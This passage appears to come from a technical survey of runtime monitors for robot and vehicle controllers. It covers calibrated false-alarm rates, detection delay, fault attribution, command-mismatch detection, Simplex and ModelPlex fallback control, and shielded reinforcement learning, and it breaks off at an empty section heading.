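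*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, without the correction from n to n + 1, and describes its false-alarm level as approximate. This shortcut matters most with few runs. With 19 runs, a common way to calculate the 95 per cent quantile gives a value just above the 18th-lowest peak, and nearly 10 per cent of new successful runs would exceed that value. With several hundred runs, the difference is negligible.

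### Comparing monitors at the same rate

The nominal false-alarm rate is the target, and the achieved rate is the one measured on new successful episodes. The surgical monitor had a nominal rate of 5 per cent and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful test runs, or 2.5 per cent. Both false alarms occurred in the same task, where the rate was 2 in 20. When the developers trained the model four times from different random starting points, the achieved rate averaged 4.7 per cent.

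Two monitors with the same nominal rate can therefore operate at different achieved rates, and the one with more false alarms may detect more failures simply because its threshold is lower. Murguia and Ruths make a similar point about the cumulative sum, which developers can compare fairly with a single-reading test only after tuning both to similar sensitivity. The surgical study shows how much this matters. Its developers calibrated all these monitors for 5 per cent, then also set each threshold afterwards to allow 5 per cent false alarms on the test runs themselves:

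| Basis of the alarm | False alarms, calibrated threshold | Failures detected, calibrated threshold | Failures detected, 5% false alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, wrist camera | 2.5% | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Unusual readings, wrist camera | 2.5% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 2.5% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| Spread of one policy's possible actions | 0% | 29.4% | 54.1% |

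At the calibrated thresholds, disagreement among policies seems slightly better than the spread of one policy's actions, but at the same false alarm rate, the spread detects far more failures. The last column is useful only for comparison, because its thresholds are set from the test runs, which aren't available when a monitor is calibrated. It is also coarse, since 5 per cent of the 20 successful test runs per task is one run.

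### When conditions change

Calibration becomes outdated as a machine ages. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the reasons a conformal guarantee may not hold in use, and recommends adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments. But if steering wears out slowly and developers keep recalibrating on recent drives, the worn steering becomes part of the baseline and the monitor never reports it.

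*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful runs of other tasks to set the threshold for tasks the monitor has never seen, so the guarantee holds only approximately for those tasks.

*CheckVLA* measured the effect of harmless changes in simulation, keeping the threshold fixed while jittering the camera, briefly covering part of the view, changing the background, or slightly moving an object or the robot's base. Unnecessary interventions rose from 4.8 to 6.5 per cent on average, and to 7.4 per cent with the partly covered view. The increase was small, but the risk network had been trained on harmless deviations. Without those in training, the average was 14.8 per cent.

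In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare a monitor for change more systematically. The monitor estimates the risk of failure from the policy's internal state. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and include these runs when they train and calibrate the monitor. They don't claim that this extends the guarantee to new conditions.

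Their method separated failures from successes better than the original monitor in simulation and on a real robot arm, but it may still not be good enough to use. With one of the two policies on the real arm, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures found, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. An alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because most of the runs failed. The F1 scores are averages over nominal false-alarm rates from 10 to 90 per cent, and most of that range is far too high for practical use.

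### How long detection takes

The surgical study replayed recordings at their original speed and measured the delay from the moment a failure became visible until the alarm, including computing time. The wrist-camera monitor detected 306 of 320 failures in simulation and on a real robot, with an average delay of 0.98 seconds for those it detected. A vehicle with the same delay would travel about 1.5 metres at walking pace and 29 metres at motorway speed before the alarm.

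The alarm's delay depended strongly on the fault. On the real robot, it came 0.07 seconds after the instrument lost its grip on the tissue, 1.58 seconds after it was misaligned for an insertion, and 1.70 seconds after the camera image froze. The developers suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for a simple sensor fault such as a frozen camera. A shorter prediction window didn't always make the alarm come sooner. On 145 failures that all the tested versions detected, the average delay was 0.86 seconds when the model predicted one step ahead, 0.53 seconds for two steps and 0.93 seconds for eight.

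Computing time is often only a small part of the delay before an alarm. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) finished within 28 milliseconds on 95 per cent of steps, on a physical arm that carries out one action every 100 milliseconds. *RoboMonitor* takes 180 to 200 milliseconds per window. In 40 trials on a real robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered no unnecessary recovery.

A correct alarm can still come too late. Annotators examined 140 simulated episodes that failed despite *CheckVLA*'s monitor. The paper attributes 31 per cent of these failures to an alarm that never came or that came when too little of the action chunk remained to correct.

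## What the two alarms together say about the cause

Each check either raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible patterns. On the toy vehicle, glare triggered only the sensor-to-command check and the slippery floor triggered only the command-to-sensor check. The pattern might be used for attribution, which means deciding which part of the loop has failed. Patel and colleagues do this in outline, attributing an alarm from the sensor-to-command check to unfamiliar surroundings or a failed or attacked sensor, and one from the command-to-sensor check to a slippery road or an electrical or mechanical failure.

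The table applies the idea to six faults, assuming that the monitor reads each command as it leaves the controller:

| Sensor-to-command check | Command-to-sensor check | Where to look first | Faults that usually produce this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | Nowhere yet | None of the six, unless the effect is small |
| Alarm | No alarm | Controller | Unfamiliar input to the controller |
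| No alarm | Alarm | Plant, or the link to the actuator | Altered command, slippery road, weak actuator, frozen camera, collision |
| Alarm | Alarm | Surroundings, or several parts | Any of the six, once the machine is in an unfamiliar situation |

Five of the six faults are in the same row. At best, the two alarms separate the controller from everything else.

### When the pattern misleads

Unfamiliar input produces its usual pattern of alarms only if both reference models handle the input better than the controller does. The sensor-to-command check raises no alarm if its reference model makes the same mistake as the controller, and it rejects a correct command if only the reference model is wrong. The predictor in the command-to-sensor check can also fail, so in a corridor with strange lighting, both checks may raise alarms although the vehicle is driving well.

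A slippery floor and a weak steering motor can look alike because either can halve the effect of every command. Both are hard to detect while the commands are small. A sensor on the steering would distinguish them. If the wheels turn to the commanded angle and the vehicle still shifts too little, the floor is the likely cause. Reaching a dry floor also helps distinguish them, because a weak motor stays weak there.

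A collision can resemble several other faults. Suppose the vehicle hits a box and stops at 0.9, which gives a residual of 0.3. If the box slides away, the next residuals are zero, so the collision looks like one bad reading. If the box stays put, the vehicle remains at 0.9, the model predicts 0.54 at every step, and the residual of 0.36 repeats as it would with a dead motor.

The frozen camera is the hardest of the six faults to diagnose. If the reading sticks at y = 1, the controller keeps commanding −0.8, which is the right command for that reading, so the sensor-to-command check raises no alarm. The command-to-sensor check raises an alarm because it predicts a reading of 0.6 and receives 1. The vehicle is actually moving 0.4 metres per step, and after five steps it is a metre off the centreline on the other side. With a dead actuator, the vehicle would stay at 1, but the monitor would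 record the same readings and commands. No algorithm can tell the two faults apart using only those two signals. A wheel-rotation sensor could distinguish them, and so could the raw images, because a working camera on a stationary vehicle still produces slightly different noise in every frame.

Patel and colleagues' attribution of sensor failures also needs a qualification. A camera that goes black may well confuse the controller and trigger the sensor-to-command check, but a frozen camera delivers an ordinary frame and the command fits it, so the check does not fire.

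When both checks raise alarms, their order can help identify the cause. If a vehicle slides on a wet floor, its motion differs from the prediction first, and the controller may not make a mistake until the camera faces a wall at an odd angle. But if the command-to-sensor check waits for several frames and the other doesn't, the alarms may come in the opposite order to the faults.

Attributing a fault also relies on the check that raised no alarm, and that check may have missed the fault. Suppose the sensor-to-command check catches 60 of 100 controller faults, and half of the 100 lead to commands so unusual that the plant model mispredicts their effect, which triggers the command-to-sensor check. If the two checks respond independently, 30 faults trigger only the sensor-to-command check, 30 trigger both, 20 trigger neither, and 20 trigger only the command-to-sensor check and look like faults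 in the plant.

### Where the monitor reads the command

The remaining fault, a command altered on its way to the actuator, can produce any of the four patterns. Suppose the controller sends −0.8 at y = 1, and a fault in the link turns this into −0.2. The vehicle moves to 0.9. A monitor can read the command at the controller, before the link, or at the actuator, after it, and the two checks need not use the same place:

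| Sensor-to-command check reads | Command-to-sensor check reads | Command residual | Offset residual | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the controller (−0.8) | At the controller (−0.8) | 0 | 0.3 | Command-to-sensor alarm only |
| At the actuator (−0.2) | At the actuator (−0.2) | 0.6 | 0 | Sensor-to-command alarm only |
| At the actuator (−0.2) | At the controller (−0.8) | 0.6 | 0.3 | Both alarms |
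| At the controller (−0.8) | At the actuator (−0.2) | 0 | 0 | No alarm |

If both checks read the command at the actuator, an engineer would suspect the controller, even though it worked correctly. In the last arrangement the fault goes undetected, because each check receives the copy of the command that will pass it. Patel and colleagues staged their crashes with the arrangement that sets off both alarms, giving one check the driver's overriding commands and the other the controller's original commands.

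The monitor works best if it reads the command both as it leaves the controller and as it reaches the actuator, then compares the two. If the controller sent −0.8 and the actuator received −0.2, the link is at fault, and the monitor can detect this without a model. Developers only have to allow for intended changes, such as a limiter that clips large commands.

Even this comparison misses the fault if the numbers arrive intact but the robot's software interprets them differently than the controller intended. For example, a controller might send (0.3, 0.1) to mean 0.3 along the X axis and 0.1 along Y, while the robot's software reads the first number as the Y value. The sent and received copies are identical, but the arm moves the wrong way.

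### Commands with the wrong meaning

Zhu, Li and Tang (2026), in *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, tested whether a command-to-sensor check can detect such mismatches and name them. Their main data are 432 recorded episodes from ten tasks in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each command has seven numbers, three for the movement of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. They altered the recorded commands in five ways:

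- halving the six motion values
- swapping the X and Y axes
- reversing the sign of X
- dividing the rotation values by 57.3, as if someone had confused degrees and radians
- reversing the gripper command, so that open means closed

They kept only altered commands within the range of the training data, so a range limit would have accepted all of them.

They compared three scores. The first is the error of a linear model that predicts the change in the robot's state from the current state and command. The joint score uses a mixture of four bell curves fitted to state, command and change together, and measures how improbable the combination is. The conditional score uses the same mixture but measures only how improbable the change is, given the state and command.

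To identify the fault, the method computes a score with each of the five alterations undone and with the command unchanged, then picks the version with the lowest score. With six candidates, random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

| Score | Altered steps detected, at 2.5% false alarms | Right fault named |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction error | 46.1% | 92.7% |
| Joint score | 61.0% | 95.8% |
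| Conditional score | 65.7% | 94.6% |

The conditional score detected more than the joint score in all ten tasks, and also at false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 per cent. Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds afterwards from the test recordings so that they could compare the scores at exactly the same false-alarm rate. When they used separate calibration recordings to set the thresholds, the false-alarm rates were between 2.6 and 3.2 per cent, and detection hardly changed.

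The rates are per step and the recordings average about 122 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent means roughly three false alarms per episode, far too many for a monitor that stops the robot each time. But a mismatch of this kind persists, so a rule that accumulates evidence over several steps should detect it quickly if alarms rise from one step in forty to two steps in three. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a rule here.

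Zhu and colleagues changed the commands but kept the recorded outcomes, as with some of the edited PushT sequences. When they replaced those outcomes with a learned model's estimate of what the altered commands would have done, the joint score's median detection rate fell from 63.8 to 23.8 per cent. The table of reading points gives reason to expect this fall, because a monitor that reads the command the robot actually obeys has little to detect. Zhu and colleagues caution that the estimates are not real robot motion. On another dataset, the replacement sometimes raised detection.

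### Why the best detector wasn't the best at naming

The joint score, which names faults best, differs from the conditional score by one term. It adds a measure of how unusual the combination of state and command is. This term can be split again, which gives

joint score = −log p(change | state, command) − log p(command | state) − log p(state)

where p is the probability density under the mixture and the vertical bar means "given". The three parts are familiar. They are a command-to-sensor check, a sensor-to-command check and a novelty detector, added together. The conditional score is the command-to-sensor part alone.

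The formula suggests why the extra parts hurt detection but help naming. The numbers here are invented:

| | Change, given state and command | Command, given state | State | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, ordinary moment | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| No fault, rare moment | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| X and Y swapped | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Same step after undoing a swap | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Same step after undoing a sign reversal | 2.0 | 5 | 1 | 8.0 |

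A conditional threshold of 4 catches the swapped axes and raises no false alarm. Unusual but harmless states push the joint score's threshold up. Here it has to be high enough to accept the rare moment, which scores 10, so it misses the swap, which scores 9.

All candidate causes share the same state and observed movement, so the state part of the joint score can't affect which cause is named, but the command part can. Correcting for a sign reversal and correcting for a swap explain the movement about equally well, and the conditional score favors the sign reversal by 0.1. In that state, though, the robot rarely gives the command that a sign reversal would imply, so the joint score correctly favors the swap.

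The measured difference in naming the cause is small, at 1.2 percentage points, and comes from ten similar tasks. Both scores come from a single fitted mixture, so a monitor can use the conditional score to raise the alarm and the joint score to name the cause.

### Faults the method missed or misnamed

Adding 0.05 to every X command triggered alarms on only 3.4 per cent of steps, about the same rate as with no fault. But when the offset was among the candidate explanations, ranking them by joint score identified the right one 73 per cent of the time. Ranking explanations is easier than detecting a fault because it compares versions of the same step, whereas detecting a fault requires distinguishing that step from all the normal ones. The ranking still isn't precise enough to repair commands automatically. When Zhu and colleagues estimated the size of an offset, they were within 0.01 in only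 49 per cent of cases.

Short delays also went largely undetected. The linear model improved detection over simple checks on the command alone by only half a percentage point for a delay of one frame, about 4 points for two frames, 29 for four and 92 for sixteen. A robot's command changes little from one frame to the next, so the previous command usually fits the movement nearly as well as the current one.

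The method failed on two collections of recordings from other robots. On DROID, the joint score detected 1.9 per cent of scale errors, 7.8 per cent of swapped axes and 8.7 per cent of reversed signs. On the three tasks in HYDRA, it detected between 10.6 and 12.1 per cent of altered steps, and several redesigns didn't fix this. Detection reached 60 per cent on a different arm, but only one task was available. The method's success on LIBERO is therefore little reason to expect it to work on a robot where it hasn't been tested.

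An incomplete list of candidate faults can also cause misattribution. Zhu and colleagues removed one fault at a time from the list and allowed the method to give no answer when its confidence was low. On average, it gave no answer in 74 per cent of cases. When the missing fault was the reversed X sign, it gave no answer in only 37 per cent, and in 65 per cent it attributed the fault to swapped axes. An engineer who trusted that result would swap two correct axes and leave the sign reversed.

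### Working backwards from the motion

Instead of trying a list of candidate faults, a monitor can estimate from the motion which command the machine seems to have obeyed. The 2018 camera monitor does this by comparing 15 predicted frames. An inverse model does it directly: it receives the readings before and after a movement and returns the command that would normally have caused it. For the toy vehicle, the inverse model is

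u(implied) = 2 × (y(next) − y)

On the slippery floor, it returns −0.4, half the command sent.

In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this to correct a robot arm while it works. Their inverse model is a neural network that takes the arm's position and motion over four consecutive steps and returns the six arm commands. They trained it on 1,200 simulated runs of a healthy arm. In three quarters of the action chunks, they scaled the commands by random factors and added random offsets, so the commands varied independently of the policy's planned actions.

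For each of the six directions of movement, RoboAda keeps three hypotheses about the relation between the sent command x and the implied command v:

- nothing has changed: v = x
- a gain and an offset: v = ax + b
- a state-dependent error: v = ax + b(state), where the offset varies with, for example, whether the hand is holding something

A few steps show how the hypotheses come apart. The gain in this invented example is 0.5, and the offset is −0.1:

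| Step | Command sent | Implied if unchanged | Implied with a gain of 0.5 | Implied with a constant offset | Implied with an offset only while holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small command, hand empty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Large command, hand empty | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Large command, holding an object | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the large command distinguishes the gain from the constant offset, because both imply 0.1 for the small command. The constant offset and the load in the hand differ only while the hand is empty, so the monitor needs steps from before and after the grasp.

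A flexible hypothesis can always fit past data at least as well as a simple one, so RoboAda makes each hypothesis predict the new implied commands before it learns from them. After every chunk of 16 steps, it updates an evidence score for each hypothesis:

L(new) = 0.6 L(old) + 0.25 × (log-probability of the chunk's implied commands)

The weight of a hypothesis is proportional to the exponential of L. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and each chunk's log-probability is 8 higher under the gain hypothesis than under the unchanged one. The gain hypothesis then leads in L by 2 after one chunk and by 3.2 after two, which gives it 88 per cent and 96 per cent of the weight, respectively. Random jitter in the motion favours no hypothesis for long, so the weight stays spread across them.

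With random disturbances that averaged out to zero, one policy completed 58.9 per cent of its tasks without any correction. When Zhang and colleagues used only the state-dependent hypothesis, success fell to 31.2 per cent because the correction reacted to the noise. With all three hypotheses, success was 62.8 per cent.

With every command weakened to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of its normal effect, the estimated gain reached the true value within four to six chunks, or 64 to 96 steps. A heavy load appeared as a downward offset that began at the grasp, and reduced controller stiffness appeared as a lower gain. The estimates therefore describe a fault's effect but don't identify the faulty part, since a weak motor and a soft controller can both lower the gain. They are still more informative than a single mismatch score. One of the policies, Cosmos Policy, predicts its own future camera images. The gap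 between predicted and observed features separated runs with a changed gain or stiffness from normal ones almost perfectly, with ranking scores of 0.97 or higher, but a large gap doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

Once RoboAda has an estimate, it adjusts the next commands. With a gain of 0.5 and no offset, it sends −1.6 where the policy planned −0.8, if the arm accepts commands that large. It corrects less when the estimate is uncertain. A separate test for delay compares the commands with the motion at different time lags. Over eleven physical changes and five policies, the average success rate rose from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent. With no physical change, it stayed within 4 points of the uncorrected policy's rate. These results all come from simulation, and the method does not guarantee that the corrected loop remains stable.

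The right correction depends on identifying the cause correctly. An arm pressing against a person's hand moves less than commanded, just as an arm with a weak motor does. If the monitor attributes the shortfall to a weak motor, it will make the arm push harder against the hand. The eleven changes did not include a blocked arm.

### Resistance of unknown cause

A driverless car run by the company Cruise met resistance of this kind in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another car had struck a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and stopped with her underneath. According to a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over and dragged her along the road.

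About four seconds into this movement, the accumulated difference in rotation between the left rear wheel and the other wheels put the car into what the analysis calls a degraded state. This made it stop, after about 6 metres. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

The wheel comparison detected a problem but didn't identify its cause. According to Koopman, the car detected an anomaly in its motion but didn't recognise that a person was trapped. Wheel speeds alone could hardly have shown this, since ice or a damaged wheel can also make one wheel turn differently from the rest. Other sensors provided evidence that could have identified the cause. The software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and the left side camera showed her legs until the car came to its final stop.

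## Fallback control and the guarantees it allows

An alarm protects people only if something acts on it, so in many systems the monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller, called the fallback. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software while a system is running.

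*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller normally steers the machine and doesn't need any proofs about its behaviour. A high-assurance controller can keep the machine safe, though perhaps slowly or clumsily. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when a command may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

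*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable ones, in which the fallback can also keep the machine within the limits from then on. A car 5 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 10 metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, so designers commonly add a margin for how far the state can move in one control cycle.

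A fallback can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre in Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives this example and describes a disagreement about how much engineers must prove. One school requires extensive verification of the fallback and the switching logic, while the other makes no assumptions about the fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof of the fallback with runtime checks. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

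### Two checks from one proof

The Simplex architecture doesn't specify how to derive the switching rule. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives it from a model of the machine and a proof that the model is safe. The model has a controller part, which lists the commands allowed in each state, and a plant part, which describes how the machine then moves. The proof covers every sequence of allowed commands, so it holds however a controller chooses among them.

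Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall. Its sensors measure its speed and its distance from the wall. Once a second, the controller either accelerates at 2 m/s² or brakes at 5 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, the vehicle needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it needs 10 metres at 10 m/s.

The model always allows braking. It allows acceleration only if the vehicle could still stop after accelerating for a full second. At 10 m/s, the vehicle would cover 11 metres in that second and reach 12 m/s, from which it needs another 14.4 metres to stop, so the model allows acceleration only at 25.4 metres or more from the wall. This condition is the controller monitor. If a learned controller commands acceleration at 25 metres, the monitor replaces the command with braking, and the vehicle stops 15 metres from the wall.

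The model monitor checks whether the next reading is consistent with the plant part of the model. If the vehicle is 25 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and brakes for one second, it should then be 17.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. The monitor raises an alarm if the readings differ from these values by more than the tolerance.

To get such conditions automatically, ModelPlex uses a theorem prover. It starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier reading to the later one, and simplifies this until only arithmetic remains. For a water tank with level x, maximum level m, and at most ε seconds between control decisions, the main conditions on the flow f are

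−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

x(next) = x + ft

where t is the time since the last reading. The first line checks the controller and the second checks the plant. At runtime, the monitor only has to insert numbers. The controller monitor for the tank contains 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The largest of the four that Mitsch and Platzer generated fully automatically, for a car that obeys speed limits, contains 163. Their faster method took between 0.3 and 23 seconds per monitor.

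A monitor that checks only whether the tank is overflowing detects the problem too late to do anything about it. Mitsch and Platzer show that checking the condition that the proof shows is true at every step has the same weakness. An alarm can't help once the vehicle is too close to stop, so the monitor has to reject the command that would bring it that close.

The two monitors are a sensor-to-command check and a command-to-sensor check. Unlike a check trained on recordings, the controller monitor accepts any manoeuvre the proof covers, even one that no driver ever recorded. It also accepts a controller that keeps braking on an empty road for no reason. That fault is a nuisance but can't make the vehicle hit the wall, and a check trained on recordings would probably detect it.

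### Testing the premises

The argument that the vehicle never hits the wall needs these premises:

- The vehicle starts in a state from which it can stop.
- The readings are correct, within a known error.
- Every command passes through the controller monitor, which runs once a second.
- Until the next reading, the vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- The fallback, braking, works whenever it takes over.

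If these conditions all hold, the vehicle can still stop at the end of the current second, whichever allowed command the controller chose. The same reasoning then applies to each later second of the drive.

Checking the starting state when the system is switched on is easy but necessary. If a person drives to within 8 metres of the wall at 10 m/s and then switches to automatic control, no command can prevent a crash.

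The premise about readings allows for ordinary measurement error. If the distance may be wrong by half a metre, the minimum distance for acceleration rises from 25.4 to 25.9 metres. The proof needs a distance in metres, but learned controllers often rely on camera images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar method as working on symbolic states, which are named quantities such as distance and speed. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the guarantee holds only if the estimate's error stays within the margin allowed. An attacker who can falsify the reading can also defeat the rule.

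An ordinary software crash can break the assumption that the monitor checks every command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the high-performance controller. If the operating system crashes and takes down the fallback controller or the decision module, the plant loses that protection. One remedy is to run the fallback controller and the decision module on separate hardware. *S3A* (2012) describes such a design and extends it to protect against malware by having the decision module monitor the computer's state as well as the plant's.

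The premise about how the vehicle moves is the weakest. Suppose the road is wet, so the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² instead of 5, and the vehicle is 26 metres from the wall at 10 m/s:

| Time | Distance | Speed | Command | Model monitor | Needed to stop on a dry road | Needed to stop on the wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 26 m | 10 m/s | Accelerate | No alarm | 10 m | 16.7 m |
| 1 s | 15 m | 12 m/s | Brake | No alarm | 14.4 m | 24 m |
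| 2 s | 4.5 m | 9 m/s | Brake | Alarm | 8.1 m | 13.5 m |

At the start, acceleration is allowed because 26 metres is more than 25.4. The vehicle accelerates normally, so the readings after one second fit the model. The fault first shows after one second of braking, when the vehicle should be at 5.5 metres and 7 m/s but isn't. The model monitor raises its alarm at that reading, the earliest that could have shown the fault, but the vehicle still hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

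Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this limit. Their theorem for the model monitor guarantees that the machine is safe now if all consecutive readings so far fit the model. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will still be safe a second later. A departure from the model may already have made the system unsafe by the time the monitor detects it.

The alarm also gives reason to doubt the fallback, because the proof that braking stops the vehicle in time uses the plant model that the readings have just contradicted. In the example, the fallback is already running when the alarm comes, and it depends on the brakes that have failed to perform.

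ModelPlex accounts for such departures with a prediction monitor. Before a command goes out, the monitor checks whether any departure from the plant model, up to a stated bound, could take the machine out of the proved region before the next control cycle. Mitsch and Platzer argue that some bound is unavoidable, since no controller can guarantee safety if reality may differ arbitrarily from the model.

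But the prediction covers only one cycle, and the road can stay wet for longer. A bound on only the brakes doesn't change the second of acceleration, which still ends at 15 metres and 12 m/s. The proved region includes this state because the model assumes dry brakes, so developers also have to put the weaker brakes into the proved model. Mitsch and Platzer's second model of the tank similarly includes bounds on sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance.

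If the model sets braking at 3 m/s² or more, the vehicle needs 11 + 12²/6 = 35 metres ahead of it before it may accelerate. At 26 metres, the monitor makes it brake, and it stops with about 9 metres to spare. But it has to start braking almost 10 metres earlier on dry roads too. On ice, where the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s², the vehicle would need 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and the new guarantee wouldn't hold either.

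Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in a simulation of the tank, with a control decision every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller chose a flow that would have overfilled the tank, so the controller monitor replaced it with draining. From 12 to 14 seconds, an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 disturbed the level. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the commands were correct, but the model monitor raised an alarm at 14 seconds. The tank didn't overflow because the disturbance had added only 0.1, and the maximum level was 1. The main difference between this tank and the vehicle on the wet road is how much can go wrong in one control cycle.

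Even when the plant behaves as expected, the fallback must be safe for the particular system and situation. In a train model in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), braking is always allowed, which makes it an obvious fallback. A drone has no equivalent, because it falls if it stops its motors. According to the same paper, tools like ModelPlex require the user to specify a fallback for each case. The car in San Francisco dragged the pedestrian along the road while pulling over, which would normally be a cautious response to a collision.

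A fallback that can recover from only a few states makes the system conservative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the fallback's recoverable region limits every switching rule. Some designers therefore use several fallbacks instead of one.

### Monitors around a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner tries commands and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, so it may have to hit walls to learn to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) puts both ModelPlex monitors around such a learner.

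Each command has a condition under which it is proved safe, and the learner can choose only commands whose conditions hold. In the braking example on a dry road at 10 m/s, the learner can accelerate or brake at 30 metres, but only brake at 20. It can still learn when accelerating is worthwhile. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to enforce this kind of restriction. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects any unsafe choice the learner makes.

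The model monitor also checks the readings. If the readings contradict the model, Fulton and Platzer's learner stops pursuing its normal reward and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner preserves the safety guarantee of the original model. They report that it also kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning in a simple model of adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the one ahead.

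*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes using a numerical version of the monitor as the reward when the system is outside the model, which tends to pull it back towards safe states. This reward encourages the learner to return to safe states but doesn't guarantee that it will. On the wet road, the vehicle reaches the wall about half a second after the alarm, too soon for the controller to learn anything.

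The overview also describes the simpler option of training the learner without monitors and adding them only when it goes into use. This leaves the machine unprotected during training unless training takes place in simulation. The learner may also come to rely on commands that the monitor will later reject, in which case the monitor would take over often.

Fulton and Platzer later extended the method to several models in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because a single model is rarely enough in varied surroundings. With one model for dry roads and one for wet roads, a cautious learner would accelerate only at 35 metres or more from the wall, where both models allow it. Braking briefly far from the wall would show which model is right, and if the road is dry, the learner could again accelerate at 25.4 metres or more. The 2019 overview describes how a system can use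 its monitors to plan such experiments.

### Rewriting the rest of the plan

No proof covers a robot arm gathering tableware in a kitchen, because nobody has a suitable model of the kitchen. After an alarm, *CheckVLA* has the policy replan the rest of the action chunk.

The policy needs about 0.3 seconds to make a new plan, and the robot carries out three more actions of the old plan in the meantime. The new plan has to begin with those three actions so that the arm doesn't jerk when it switches. If the risk score is only just above the threshold, the rest of the new plan stays close to the old one. The higher the score, the more the policy can change.

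The developers tested several versions on 50 simulated kitchen tasks:

| When and how the robot replans | Policy calls per episode | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of each chunk | 7.8 | 23.1% |
| Also at fixed intervals | 10.1 | 27.6% |
| On an alarm, keeping a fixed share of the old plan | 10.0 | 31.5% |
| On an alarm, keeping less when the risk is higher | 10.0 | 34.1% |
| The same, with a memory of earlier stages | 10.2 | 36.1% |

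More frequent replanning helps even without a monitor, so the alarm should be compared with replanning at fixed intervals. The alarm raised success by 3.9 percentage points over that baseline, with nearly the same number of policy calls. The other 4.6 points came from better rewriting and from the memory, which gives the policy a record of the steps it has completed. The full system still failed on about 90 per cent of episodes in the hardest group, multi-step tasks that weren't in its training data.

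The developers also measured what a single repair achieves. They saved the simulation at the moment of the first alarm in disturbed episodes, then continued from there with and without a repair. "Rescued" is the share of runs that would have failed but succeeded after the repair, and "harmed" is the share that would have succeeded but failed:

| Response to the alarm | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
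| Wait for the end of the chunk | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Replace the rest of the plan entirely | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| Keep a fixed share of the old plan | 12.8% | 3.7% |
| Keep less when the risk is higher | 16.9% | 2.8% |

Even the best repair saved only about one failing run in six. Letting the robot replan again after later alarms worked better, raising success in the disturbed episodes to 47.6 per cent. On undisturbed episodes set aside for testing, repairs raised success from 61.4 to 68.9 per cent.

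This differs from Simplex because the policy that generates the repair also generated the plan that failed. A new observation of the table may be enough to recover from a slipped mug, but a policy that hasn't learned to hold that kind of mug will probably drop the next one too. The developers don't guarantee safety after a repair. A wrong grasp in a simulated kitchen has minor consequences, so a response that helps more often than it harms is useful there, but the same odds would be unacceptable for a car approaching a wall.

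### Taking over with a learned model

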